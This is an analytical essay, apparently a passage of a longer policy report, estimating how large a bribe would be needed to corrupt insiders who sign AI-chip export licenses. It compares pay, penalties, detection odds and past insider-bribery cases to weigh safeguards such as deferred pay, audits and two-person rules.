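Nvidia also pays its employees partly in stock that vests only if they stay until set dates. Anyone the company dismisses loses their unvested shares. According to edgar.tools' *Stock-Based Compensation* (2026), employees were due to receive 188 million such shares after 25 January 2026. Divided evenly among 42,000 employees, that would be about 4,500 shares each, worth $363,000 at their average value when Nvidia awarded them.

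The shares have since become more valuable. Those that vested in the year to January 2026 were worth $22.2 billion on their vesting dates, up from $8.2 billion two years earlier. The 2026 figure is about $529,000 per employee, more than the median employee's total pay for the year. The average is higher because the pay figure counts stock at its value when awarded, and because senior staff hold far more stock than others. An assumed $1 million of unvested stock is therefore about two years' vesting at that average rate, but its value would drop if Nvidia's share price fell.

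Executives have much more to lose. Nvidia's general counsel earned $14.3 million in 2025 and owned 2.7 million shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Legal Chief’s Compensation Fell to $14.3 Million in 2025* (2026). Three more years at that pay would be worth over $40 million. Shares already owned are not at risk in the same way as unvested ones, though a court could take some of their value in fines. But executives seldom approve individual signatures, so a briber would probably need to pay an engineer or an official instead.

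If the Commerce Department signed chip licenses, its licensing officers would have far less to lose than Nvidia's engineers. An experienced specialist in Washington earns roughly $150,000 a year on the federal pay scale and receives no stock. Assuming an officer could earn $50,000 a year after a conviction, the lost pay would total $2 million over 20 years, before counting any effect on a pension. That is less than half the $5 million in pay and stock that the Nvidia engineer would lose.

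### Maximum penalties

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The U.S. Code applies the same maximum to anyone who willfully attempts a violation, conspires to commit one or helps someone else commit one. An insider could therefore face charges without shipping a chip, but prosecutors would have to connect the signature to an illegal export. A law that created chip licenses could remove that requirement by making it a crime to sign a license corruptly.

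BIS can also impose administrative penalties without a criminal trial. In January 2025, the maximum was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For 10,000 B300s at $69,000 each, twice the value would be almost $1.4 billion. No engineer could pay that, so once a fine is large enough to bankrupt the insider, raising it further does not increase *L*.

Other federal laws could apply, depending on who the insider was and what the insider did:

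| Offense | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|
| Willful export control violation | 20 years |
| Wire fraud, including taking a bribe to betray an employer | 20 years |
| Bribery of a federal official | 15 years |
| Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government | 15 years |
| Stealing trade secrets for anyone else | 10 years |

The bribery statute covers licensing officers but not ordinary employees of a private company, so prosecutors would probably charge a corrupt Nvidia engineer with wire fraud. The economic espionage law, which sets the last two maximums, might not cover someone who signed firmware without taking or disclosing a secret.

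Maximum sentences add up quickly when prosecutors bring several charges. A defendant in Alabama faced two counts of violating export controls, one of smuggling, seven of money laundering and two of conspiracy, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. At the maximums the article gives, the ten counts other than conspiracy add up to 190 years, though a court is unlikely to impose a sentence that long.

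### Sentences that courts have imposed

In June 2026, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The statutory maximum is about 20 years.

Several larger cases have yet to reach sentencing. Willy Sun, a contractor for Supermicro, pleaded guilty to four counts in a scheme that prosecutors say diverted about $2.5 billion of servers, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to provide information and testify if prosecutors ask, and the court will sentence him in September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in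 May 2027.

Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case over Nvidia chips. The Justice Department said he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of them. Covering Katy News reported that he faced up to ten years for smuggling and five for the export charge, and that his cooperation could earn him a shorter sentence. Prosecutors often trade lower penalties for testimony. A signing insider could probably reduce their expected sentence by naming the buyer, but this would increase the danger to everyone else involved.

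Related cases suggest what a trusted employee might face:

- Chenguang Gong, an engineer, took more than 3,600 files from his employer, including technology for detecting missile launches. A judge sentenced him to 46 months, fined him $100,000 and ordered him to pay $77,408 in restitution, according to the Justice Department.
- Gregory Muñoz helped obtain laboratory products by fraud for illegal export to China. He received 18 months and forfeited $100,000, according to the Justice Department's *Company Insider Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*. A co-conspirator received 43 months, which the court later cut to 30.
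- A Washington state resident received 18 months for conspiring to evade export restrictions on Russia (Law360's *Wash. Resident Gets 18 Months For Russia Export Conspiracy*).

Together with the AI chip sentence, and counting the co-conspirator's reduced term, these five terms have a median of 18 months. They are too few and too varied to predict a signer's sentence. Someone who corruptly unlocked thousands of chips might well get a much longer term, since the benefit to the buyer would be very large and the signer would have abused a position of trust. But past cases would give an insider little reason to expect 20 years.

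The authorities might also fail to convict someone they had caught. In a Houston chip smuggling case, the judge ordered the government to hand over White House communications about its China policy, then reversed himself and delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). EconoTimes reviewed five cases and reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of them. An insider whose employer discovered the bribe would lose the job even without a conviction, but if only half of the insiders caught went to prison, the expected loss from a ten-year term would halve.

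### A bribe for a $15 million loss

Suppose a signing insider would lose $4 million of future pay, $1 million of unvested stock and ten years of freedom, each worth $1 million to the insider. All of these numbers are assumptions. Together they make *L* $15 million. If the authorities recovered the whole bribe, the smallest acceptable payment would be:

- **20 percent chance of detection:** 0.2 × $15 million ÷ 0.8 = $3.75 million
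- **50 percent:** 0.5 × $15 million ÷ 0.5 = $15 million
- **90 percent:** 0.9 × $15 million ÷ 0.1 = $135 million

Even the last figure is well below $630 million, which is what a year's use of 10,000 B300s would be worth at US rental rates. On these assumptions, the buyer could easily afford to bribe one insider.

The $135 million figure depends on the authorities finding all the money. An insider who expected to keep some of it after an arrest, perhaps by leaving it with relatives abroad, would accept less:

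| Chance of detection | Authorities recover everything | They recover half | They recover nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.75 million | $3.3 million | $3 million |
| 50% | $15 million | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| 90% | $135 million | $24.5 million | $13.5 million |

When detection is likely, recovering the money matters more than almost anything else. Authorities can sometimes do this outside the United States. Two of Sun's accounts at a Taiwanese bank are frozen, according to EconoTimes. A payment that never left China would be harder to reach.

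The formula has another weakness when detection is likely, because it assumes that people care only about the average outcome. Most people would refuse a $135 million bribe if they had a 90 percent chance of going to prison and a 10 percent chance of keeping the money. They might refuse a far larger sum too, because the second $50 million would change their lives much less than the first.

Nobody knows the real chance of detection. Epoch AI's median assumption that a quarter of chip diversion is detected would give a reservation bribe of $5 million, and its range of 10 to 80 percent would give $1.7 million to $60 million. Those percentages describe smuggling, and a signer's position is different. A signature leaves a record with the signer's name, so an investigator who found the chips would know whom to question, but finding them might take years. Caleb Withers of CNAS says that BIS suffers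 from "chronic underresourcing," according to CyberScoop.

Short licenses raise the chance of detection because the insider has to keep signing. If each round of renewals carried a 2 percent chance of detection, a bribe for a single round would have to be about $300,000. Over the 57 rounds in a year, the chance of detection would reach 68 percent, and the total bribe would have to be about $32 million. At 5 percent per round, the total for the year would be $264 million. An insider who signed firmware that removes the limits would take the risk of signing only once, although someone could still discover the release later.

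### The price of a year in prison

Two-thirds of the $15 million comes from valuing a prison year at $1 million, and there is little basis for that number because prison years have no market price. The $4 million already includes the lost salary, so the $1 million has to represent only the loss of liberty, including time with children, health and reputation.

The available comparisons give lower figures, but they measure different things. Under federal law, a wrongly convicted person can receive up to $50,000 for each year of imprisonment. Congress chose that limit, and few people would volunteer for prison at that rate. The US Department of Transportation has in recent years valued preventing one death at about $13 million when deciding whether safety measures are worthwhile. Over an assumed 40 remaining years of life, that is $325,000 a year. But the $13 million is based on how people trade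 money against very small risks, such as the extra pay for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who accepts $1,300 for a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death would not accept $13 million for certain death.

The next table varies the value of a prison year and the length of the sentence. It keeps pay and stock at $5 million and assumes a 50 percent chance of detection, which makes the reservation bribe equal to the loss.

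| Assumed value of a prison year | Two-year sentence | Ten-year sentence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $5.1 million | $5.5 million |
| $325,000 | $5.7 million | $8.3 million |
| $1 million | $7 million | $15 million |
| $3 million | $11 million | $35 million |

A two-year sentence is closer to what courts have imposed in the cases above. With that sentence, the reservation bribe depends much less on the value assigned to a year in prison, staying between about $5 million and $11 million even as that value rises sixtyfold. Doubling the statutory sentence would have little effect if courts kept imposing two-year terms.

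The first year in prison may do more harm than any later year, because that is when a person loses their job, reputation and home life. If the first year accounts for most of the harm, an insider would demand nearly as large a bribe to risk two years as to risk ten. Someone with young children or elderly parents might consider the later years worse.

### Leaving with the money

An insider who left the country before anyone noticed would lose the $5 million of pay and stock for certain but might never go to prison. The reservation bribe would then be about $5 million, whatever the chance of detection at home. With *L* at $15 million, leaving is cheaper for the insider than staying if the chance of detection is above 25 percent. Better detection would therefore stop raising the bribe beyond that point.

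This makes the $135 million figure look doubtful. A buyer wouldn't have to pay that much if the insider were willing to leave the country for $5 million. A Chinese company might also offer a job that replaced most of the lost salary. If the job replaced all of the salary, the insider would need only $1 million to cover the lost stock.

Some defendants in export cases have avoided arrest. When prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges in March, the Justice Department said that Steven Chang, who had worked for the company in Taiwan, was a fugitive. EconoTimes reported on 1 December that he was still at large and living in Taiwan. Chang is a Taiwanese citizen, so his case is weaker evidence that an engineer in California, who would have to leave home, could also avoid arrest. In another case, prosecutors asked the court to hold Greg Lui, the owner of a California computer company, without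 bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. A signer who waited until after an arrest to flee might therefore be unable to.

Flight can also fail. Greece extradited a Bulgarian man named Dimitrov to Texas in August 2024 over a scheme to export sensitive American technology. He spent 38 months in custody before a judge sentenced him to time served, although his father and another defendant remain fugitives, according to the Justice Department (2026). If an insider who fled had a 20 percent chance of capture, ten years in prison and loss of the money, the reservation bribe would rise to:

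($5 million + 0.2 × $10 million) ÷ 0.8 = $8.75 million

Exile is also a loss. An insider might have to leave a spouse, sell a house in a hurry and depend on a foreign government for protection that it could later trade away. For someone who valued this loss at $5 million and faced no risk of capture, the price of a bribe would be $10 million. Someone with family in the country where the buyer operated might feel the loss much less, or not at all.

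The insider's departure would alert the employer, who would review everything that person had approved. If the buyer depended on short licenses, the renewals would stop and the chips would stop working. An insider who plans to flee is therefore better suited to a buyer who wants one valuable signature, such as a very long license or firmware that removes limits. This is another reason to set a low ceiling on each chip license and to guard firmware signing more closely.

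### Debt, grievance, coercion and conscience

Two people with the same job and salary can require very different bribes. An engineer about to be dismissed has little future pay from the company to lose. If the stock is also about to lapse, *L* falls from $15 million to $10 million, and an insider with no ties at home could leave for almost nothing. Approaching retirement has a similar effect because the salary will soon end.

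A person in debt who must find $500,000 this month to keep a house may value that sum far more than the same amount spread over later years, and may give less thought to an investigation two years away. Insiders can also misjudge the risk. The formula uses the insider's own estimate of the chance of detection, so an insider who believed the chance was 10 percent when it was really 50 would accept $1.7 million instead of $15 million.

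Coercion changes the comparison because refusing now also brings a loss. Suppose someone threatens the insider with harm that the insider would pay $7.5 million to avoid. At a 50 percent chance of detection, the expected loss from cooperating is also $7.5 million, so the reservation bribe falls to zero. A threat against a relative might sway someone who would refuse any bribe. Whoever makes the threat also risks that the insider will call the police.

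Aggrieved insiders may take a bribe because they feel underpaid or because they want to hurt their employer. Those who want to hurt their employer already have a reason to sign, so a small payment may be enough. The same is true of insiders who sympathize with the buyer's country. A screening program that looks only at bank accounts would miss both of these motives.

Conscience raises the reservation bribe. An insider who would pay $2 million to avoid living with having betrayed colleagues or helped a hostile government loses that amount even if nobody finds out. At a 50 percent chance of detection, this adds $4 million to the reservation bribe, because the insider has only half a chance of keeping the compensation. Others would refuse any sum, so the formula doesn't apply to them. A buyer can't easily tell these people from the rest before making an offer.

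In an office with 20 signers, if any one of them could approve a license alone, the price would be the lowest bribe that the buyer could find a signer to take. That signer might be someone in debt or about to leave, even if the other 19 would refuse any amount.

### Whether higher pay would help

Becker and Stigler proposed two remedies, which a second set of notes, *Becker, G. and G. Stigler (1974), Law Enforcement, Malfeasance* (2016), summarizes as paying enforcers more while monitoring them, and making them partners of the victims in claiming compensation. For chip licensing, higher pay is the easier of the two to apply. Rearranging the formula gives the loss that an insider must face to refuse a bribe of a given size:

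*L* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *B* ÷ *p*

To deter a $50 million bribe at a 50 percent chance of detection, *L* would have to be $50 million, which is $35 million more than in the example. For an assumed 20 signers, that would mean $700 million of extra pay. At a 90 percent chance of detection, *L* would only have to be $5.6 million, less than the insider already has at stake. Raising the chance of detection from 50 to 60 percent would lift the reservation bribe from $15 million to $22.5 million. Achieving the same increase through pay would take $7.5 million per signer, or $150 million for all 20. If audits can raise the chance of detection that much for $150 million or less, they are a better use of the money, provided the insider can't flee.

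A raise deters bribery only to the extent that the employee expects to keep earning it, because salary already spent is no longer at risk. Becker and Stigler therefore favored holding back part of the reward until retirement, as a pension that a corrupt enforcer would forfeit. Even an employee who is about to leave would then have something to lose. To keep the total cost down, they suggested that enforcers pay an entrance fee when they took the job and earn it back over their careers. But few engineers could put down several million dollars, and an employer who could keep the deposit would have a reason to accuse someone falsely.

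Deferred pay has an advantage over detection because it also raises the bribe needed to persuade an insider to flee. If the insider could flee with no risk of capture, an extra $1 million forfeited by leaving would raise that bribe by $1 million, while a better audit would add nothing. Deferred pay would make the most difference for government signers. The licensing officer in the earlier example would lose $2 million by fleeing, compared with the engineer's $5 million, so an extra $1 million in deferred pay would raise the officer's price by half. The federal pay scale leaves little room for a bonus of this size, and Congress would probably have to authorize it.

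The second remedy has no exact counterpart in chip licensing, because a corrupt signature has no individual victim who could claim damages and share them with the signer. A reward for reporting a bribe would partly serve the same purpose. If reporting an offer earned the signer $1 million, a signer who accepted the bribe would give that up, and at a 50 percent chance of detection the reservation bribe would rise by $2 million. The same $1 million in deferred pay would raise it by only $1 million, and the government would owe it to every honest signer, not just those who reported an offer. A large reward might tempt someone to invent an offer or frame a colleague, so the authorities would need evidence before they paid.

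## What bribed insiders have been paid

The $15 million loss in the engineer's example, and the bribes calculated from it, are based mostly on assumed numbers. Court records and police reports show what some real insiders accepted. None of those discussed here is known to have received more than $4 million, though a former Samsung manager allegedly did. The damage to their employers, or the cost of developing what they sold, ranged from $35 million to more than $1 billion.

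### Phone unlocks at AT&T

In the 2010s the American phone company AT&T sold handsets below cost or on installment plans, and locked them to its network so that customers would keep paying. Only AT&T could unlock them. An office that signs chip licenses would have similar power over hardware that someone else already has.

Starting in 2012, Muhammad Fahd bribed workers at an AT&T call center in Washington state to unlock phones for customers who did not qualify. The bribes came to more than $1 million, according to court documents cited in The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* (2021). One worker received $428,500 over five years, prosecutors said in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). AT&T counted about 1.9 million such phones and put its loss from unpaid handsets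 at about $201 million, according to the Department's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*.

- **Bribe per phone:** $1 million ÷ 1.9 million ≈ 53 cents
- **Bribes as a share of AT&T's loss:** $1 million ÷ $201.5 million ≈ 0.5 percent

The best-paid worker averaged $85,700 a year in bribes. Assuming a call-center salary of $35,000, that was nearly two and a half times the worker's regular pay, though the bribes came to very little per phone.

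AT&T's loss does not measure what Fahd earned. He sold the unlocks through a website, and the prosecutor said only that he made millions of dollars. Assuming he charged $20 a phone, he would have taken in $38 million, and the bribes would have been 2.6 percent of his revenue, compared with 0.5 percent of AT&T's loss. Most of the cases below have the same problem, because victims report their losses but bribers seldom report their earnings.

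The scheme continued after AT&T changed its system in 2013 to make unlocking harder. Some of the bribed workers left or lost their jobs, but others kept helping, and eventually Fahd could unlock phones himself without asking anyone to approve each one. A chip buyer whose license renewed automatically would likewise not need anyone to approve each renewal.

AT&T's engineers grew suspicious because so many unlocks came from one call center, and the company then investigated internally in 2015, about three years after the bribes began. A chip licensing office might find illicit licenses harder to spot. If it served a million lawful chips, licenses for 10,000 illicit ones would add only 1 percent to the total.

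A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison and ordered him to repay $200,620,698. Courts in related cases ordered the bribed workers to repay the rest of AT&T's loss, about $877,000. That is less than they received in bribes, although prosecutors may have recovered more from them in other ways.

### A manager's sales to a Russian broker

Peter Williams had a much better job, as general manager of Trenchant, a part of the defense company L3Harris that makes hacking tools. Over three years he stole eight software components, which the company had meant to sell only to the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker. Williams admitted that the theft cost the company $35 million, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

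How much he received is less certain. The US attorney in Washington said he sold the components for "up to $4 million" in cryptocurrency, but his contracts provided for an initial payment and further payments for support, so he may not have received all of it. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewelry. The $1.3 million is 4 percent of his employer's loss, or about $160,000 per component, and $4 million is 11 percent, or about $500,000 per component.

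His case allows a rough test of the reservation bribe. Suppose he stood to lose as much pay and stock as the Nvidia engineer, $5 million, and valued seven years in prison at $7 million. Turning the earlier formula around gives the highest chance of detection at which a bribe is still worth taking:

*p* = *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*)

With *L* at $12 million, a $4 million bribe is worth taking only if the chance of detection is below 25 percent, and a $1.3 million bribe only if it is below 10 percent. Williams may have thought the risk was that low. He may also have had less than $12 million to lose, or never made the calculation.

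His sentence was far longer than the 18-month median for the export and trade-secret cases in the last section. He faced up to ten years on each of two counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, so he received a little over a third of the maximum. A corrupt signer would also have abused a position of trust, so seven years is a more plausible guess for the signer's sentence than two or ten. With a seven-year sentence and a 50 percent chance of detection, the engineer's reservation bribe would be $12 million.

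### Samsung's memory-chip process

In April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung researcher surnamed Jeon to seven years in prison for leaking the process for making DRAM, the working memory in computers, when he moved to the Chinese chipmaker CXMT (Lee, 2026, *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*). Prosecutors said CXMT paid him about 2.9 billion won ($1.96 million) over six years (Pakistan Today, 2026, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*).

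Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won developing the process, according to a Korean newspaper cited in Edser's *We have no choice but to impose a severe punishment*. Jeon's payments were therefore about 0.2 percent of that. The comparison overstates what CXMT got from him, since one person's knowledge does not replace a whole development program, and Samsung could still use the process itself.

The payments to Jeon averaged about 483 million won ($327,000) a year and looked more like a salary than a bribe. In a related case, a former Samsung manager named Kim and his associates allegedly hired 20 engineers from Samsung and its affiliates at after-tax salaries of at least 500 million won, according to DIGITIMES. Some of this money presumably paid for real work. A chip buyer could similarly disguise a bribe to a signer as a well-paid job that starts after the signature.

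Counting only one insider also understates what a buyer may spend. If all 20 engineers had stayed for six years at 500 million won a year, they would have cost CXMT 60 billion won, or almost 4 percent of Samsung's development cost. DIGITIMES adds that Kim was accused of accepting valuables worth tens of billions of won. Even 10 billion won would be about $6.8 million, more than anyone else discussed here received, but an accusation is weaker evidence than a conviction. Financial News reports in *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) that an appeals court cut Kim's sentence from seven years to six in July 2025, because he had cooperated with prosecutors, and fined him 200 million won.

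The court that sentenced Jeon also doubted whether Samsung had paid its staff enough to protect its secrets. This is consistent with Becker and Stigler's argument that higher pay can deter corruption. But Trenchant's pay did not deter Williams, even though he was a general manager.

### A $2,700 login and a bribed help desk

The smallest payment came before one of the largest thefts. On 4 July 2025, Brazilian police arrested João Nazareno Roque, an employee of C&M Software, which connects Brazilian financial institutions to the central bank's payment system. He told police he had sold his login for about $2,700, according to The Record's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*. CyberInsider reports that he had recently moved into a junior programming job and that investigators alleged two payments, of 5,000 and 10,000 reais. Both articles report on an arrest, and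 no verdict has emerged.

Estimates of the theft ranged from 400 million to 3 billion reais, according to *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025) by LACNIC, the body that allocates internet addresses in Latin America. The central bank's preliminary figure was 800 million reais, or about $140 million. By that figure, the thieves took roughly 53,000 reais for every real they paid Roque. One victim, BMP, had recovered 160 million reais by 3 July.

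Roque may not have known how much the thieves hoped to steal, in which case he could hardly have asked for a share. Even with his login, they still had to carry out the theft and move the money. A signature on a chip license would be nearly all a briber needed, so a signer should be able to ask for more.

Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed in May 2025 that criminals had bribed support staff outside the United States to copy customers' personal data. The criminals then demanded $20 million from the company, which refused to pay, according to Claims Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 69,000 customers and that Coinbase expected the breach to cost it $180 million to $400 million.

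Coinbase did not say how much each worker received, so the bribes can't be compared with what the criminals hoped to gain. The criminals hoped to collect $20 million from Coinbase and got none of it, which shows how uncertain the return on a bribe can be. However, they also used the data to trick customers into sending them cryptocurrency.

### The US Navy's cipher keys

John Walker, a Navy warrant officer who ran radio rooms and handled the lists of settings for cipher machines, began selling those lists to the Soviet Union in 1967. They let the Soviets read the Navy's secure messages until 1984, according to the CIA's *Ultra and the Walker Case*. A Soviet defector said the Soviets deciphered over one million messages, according to Station HYPO, a website on the history of Navy codebreaking.

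The Soviets paid Walker about $1 million over almost twenty years, according to FBI Studies (2015), while WRVO (2014) reports estimates as low as several hundred thousand dollars. Station HYPO reports that he received $4,000 a month on top of his Navy salary. Over 18 years, that would come to $864,000, which fits the higher estimate and is less than a dollar for each message he compromised.

USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014) describes John Walker, who was short of money after a bar he owned did badly and accepted a few thousand dollars as a first payment. No audit caught him. The FBI learned about him from his former wife in November 1984 and arrested him the following May. By then he had three accomplices. Walker received a life sentence, and one accomplice, his Navy friend Jerry Whitworth, received 365 years and a fine of $410,000.

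Ronald Pelton did worse in his dealings with the Soviets. He had held a mid-level job at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He filed for bankruptcy in April 1979 and resigned in July, so he no longer had a government salary to lose. According to a declassified NSA history held by the National Archives, he asked the Soviets for $400,000 and settled for $35,000 plus expenses, spread over five years. At the time of his trial, the NSA's director said Pelton's disclosures amounted to "a virtual tutorial" on American eavesdropping. Pelton was sentenced to three life terms plus ten years.

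Before Walker's arrest, the Navy's two-person rule covered only the destruction of secret documents. In June 1985 the Navy ordered commanders to enforce it strictly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*. The Navy also planned to halve the number of people with security clearances, then nearly 900,000.

Two-person control of the cipher keys came after the arrest, according to a reader who commented on a blog post by the security expert Schneier (2005). The commenter, who said he had served at the time, complained that it was hard to keep one person from each of two groups available at all hours. According to research quoted in the post, *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, the earlier system was defenseless against "one rogue sailor, acting alone" because background checks were cursory, auditing was poor and a large number of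 people had access to the keys.

### Payment compared with prize

| Case | Insider's job | Payment | Loss or other measure of the prize | Payment ÷ prize | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Call-center workers | Over $1 million in total, $428,500 to one person | $201 million loss | 0.5% | 12 years for the man who paid them |
| Trenchant | General manager | $1.3–4 million | $35 million loss | 4–11% | 87 months |
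| Samsung | Researcher | $1.96 million | Over $1 billion to develop | 0.2% | 7 years |
| C&M Software | Junior programmer | $2,700 (alleged) | About $140 million stolen | 0.002% | Arrested, no verdict known |
| Coinbase | Outsourced support staff | Not disclosed | $180–400 million cost | Unknown | None known |
| US Navy keys | Warrant officer | Up to about $1 million | No market price | – | Life |
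| NSA secrets | Middle-ranking employee | $35,000 plus expenses | No market price | – | Three life terms plus 10 years |

The highest percentage is about 6,000 times the lowest, so buyers did not pay in proportion to what they gained. The Trenchant case had the smallest loss in the table and the largest payment to one person.

The insider's position explains the payments better than the value of the access does. Roque, in a junior job, allegedly took $2,700. The AT&T worker who received the most averaged $85,700 a year and the Samsung researcher $327,000, while Williams, who ran a company's operations, sold his eight components for the equivalent of $430,000 to $1.3 million a year. Pelton, who no longer had a government salary to lose, took $7,000 a year. This pattern would be expected if bribes depend on what the insider will accept rather than on what the buyer stands to gain. A buyer who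 can get a login for $2,700 has no reason to pay more, even if it gives access to a full bank account.

The evidence for this is thin. There are only a handful of cases, the payments span half a century and are not adjusted for inflation, and the prize is measured variously as development cost, stolen money or unpaid phone bills. But no plausible correction would bring 0.002 percent and 11 percent close together.

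AT&T's 0.5 percent is therefore a poor guide to the size of a chip bribe. A year's use of 10,000 B300s is worth $630 million at American rents, so a bribe at that rate would be $3.2 million. The engineer in the earlier example would refuse that amount at a 50 percent chance of detection, but the buyer could offer more. A $15 million price would be 2.4 percent of the year's value, a smaller share than Williams received.

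### When an insider can ask for more

The bribe could be much larger than the minimum the insider would accept. Any payment between that minimum, $15 million, and the buyer's maximum, $630 million, would leave both better off, and splitting the difference would put the bribe at about $322 million. The actual amount would depend on what each side knows and whom else it could deal with.

AT&T's workers had little bargaining power because many people in the same building could unlock a phone. Pelton had little once he had run out of money. Williams controlled something that few people could supply, and he presumably knew what such tools sold for. His payment was by far the largest in the table as a share of the losses.

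An insider who can sign licenses would probably have more bargaining power than an AT&T worker did, because there would be few signers and any of them could learn from the news what a B300 server costs in Shenzhen. If 20 people could each sign alone, a buyer could make them compete on price, although each approach would risk a report to the authorities. If only one person could sign, the buyer would have to meet that person's terms. Having fewer signers therefore makes it harder to find a willing one, but lets a willing one demand more.

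Besides the bribe, the buyer also pays to find insiders who might take one. According to the NSA's history, the Soviet intelligence service had twenty agents working full time on North Americans who might supply cipher keys. An organization that spends so much on the search could afford to pay the insiders it finds more, even if Walker and Pelton did not manage to get more from it.

### Insiders with more to lose

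Most of the insiders in the table were not rich. The prosecution of Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, may be better evidence about rich insiders. Prosecutors allege that he led the $2.5 billion scheme in which Willy Sun pleaded guilty, and that the scheme sent servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. As of May 2026, prosecutors had not charged Supermicro (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Liaw denies the charges and is awaiting trial as of December 2026.

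Even if the allegations are true, this was not a bribe to a signer, and Gerut mentions no payment to Liaw from a buyer. The allegations, if true, would still show that seniority and a long career do not always stop someone from breaking the rules. They would also complicate the use of stock to deter corruption. An engineer who may forfeit unvested shares has a reason to refuse a bribe, but a founder's shares may rise in value when the company sells more servers, no matter who ends up with the servers.

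Insiders can also be influenced by means other than money. Mint reports that Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 23 November 2026, after he had resigned over an alleged relationship with a woman whom American intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China. Nvidia's board said his return posed no national security risk, and its independent directors are still investigating. Neither Mint nor Marketplace's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* reports any allegation that he received a payment or did anything for China.

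### What detected cases leave out

The table includes only cases that came to light, and undiscovered bribes may be quite different. As a hypothetical example, suppose there were 50 bribes of $100,000 and 50 of $10 million, and the authorities uncovered half of the small ones but only a tenth of the large ones. Court records would then show 25 small bribes and 5 large ones, with an average of $1.75 million, although the true average was $5.05 million. If large bribes were easier to catch than small ones, the average in the records would instead be too high.

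AT&T noticed a large volume of unlocks, whereas a buyer who pays a lot for one firmware signature would leave no such trail. A wealthy buyer can also pay for precautions. But a large bribe is hard to spend quietly. Williams spent his on property, watches and holidays, and Walker's wife became suspicious when the family's money troubles suddenly ended.

Walker might never have appeared in the records. USNI News says there is no sign that counterintelligence officers knew of his ring before his former wife spoke to the FBI, and an agent at first filed her report as not worth following up. If a supervisor had not reread it a month later, the best-known sale of cipher keys might have continued, and the other cases would give no information about a spy who worked for 18 years.

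The amounts are also uncertain. Investigators can count only the payments they can trace, and insiders have an incentive to understate what they received. After Walker's sentencing, a grand jury was still looking for up to $1 million that he might have hidden, according to a copy of an official history at Cipher Machines and Cryptology. If he hid $1 million beyond what the FBI knew about, his total pay would be twice the usual estimate.

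News coverage also biases the sample, because a tiny bribe behind an enormous theft makes a better story than an ordinary bribe. Roque's $2,700 attracted attention partly because it was so small. The true range of ratios may be narrower than the table suggests, with fewer cases near the bottom.

Offers that insiders turned down are also missing, and this gap may matter most for chip licensing. Suppose the smallest bribes that 20 signers would accept are spaced evenly from $1 million to $20 million, again assumed figures. A buyer offering $2 million could corrupt two of them. The court record would show a price of $2 million, although the median signer would have wanted $10.5 million and 18 of the 20 would have refused.

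The low figure is still relevant to a buyer who needs only one signature and can get it from anyone in the office. But it is a poor estimate of the cost of bribing a particular person, such as the only engineer on duty or the colleague who must approve what a bribed signer has signed.

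## Whether money can buy two signers

A two-person rule would force a buyer to bribe two signing insiders instead of one. If each stood to lose $15 million and expected a 50 percent chance of detection, each would want $15 million, for a total of $30 million. At a 90 percent chance of detection, the total would be $270 million. A year's use of 10,000 B300s is worth $630 million at American rental rates, so the buyer could still afford to bribe both.

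### What a second bribe costs

Doubling the payment for one signer underestimates the cost of bribing two, because each could testify against the other for a lighter sentence. Suppose each signer thought there was a 20 percent chance that the other would confess to a scheme the authorities had otherwise missed. If the chance of detection started at 50 percent, it would rise to 60 percent, and bribing both would cost $45 million. If it started at 90 percent, it would rise to 92 percent, and bribing both would cost $345 million.

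Either signer could also block the deal, which would help both of them bargain. Splitting the gain evenly with a single signer gave a bribe of about $322 million. If the buyer and two signers split the gain three ways, each signer would receive $215 million and the buyer would keep $200 million instead of $308 million. The buyer would still have a reason to go ahead.

Requiring a second signer might deter small buyers. At $63,000 for a year's use of a chip, a buyer needs about 240 chips to recover a $15 million bribe and about 480 to recover two. A trader with 300 smuggled chips might therefore bribe one signer but not two. For a company with 10,000 chips, five bribes of $135 million each would cost more than the year's use. At $15 million each, the regulator would need more than 42 signers, and no office could work with that many approvals for every license.

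### Finding two people before anyone reports

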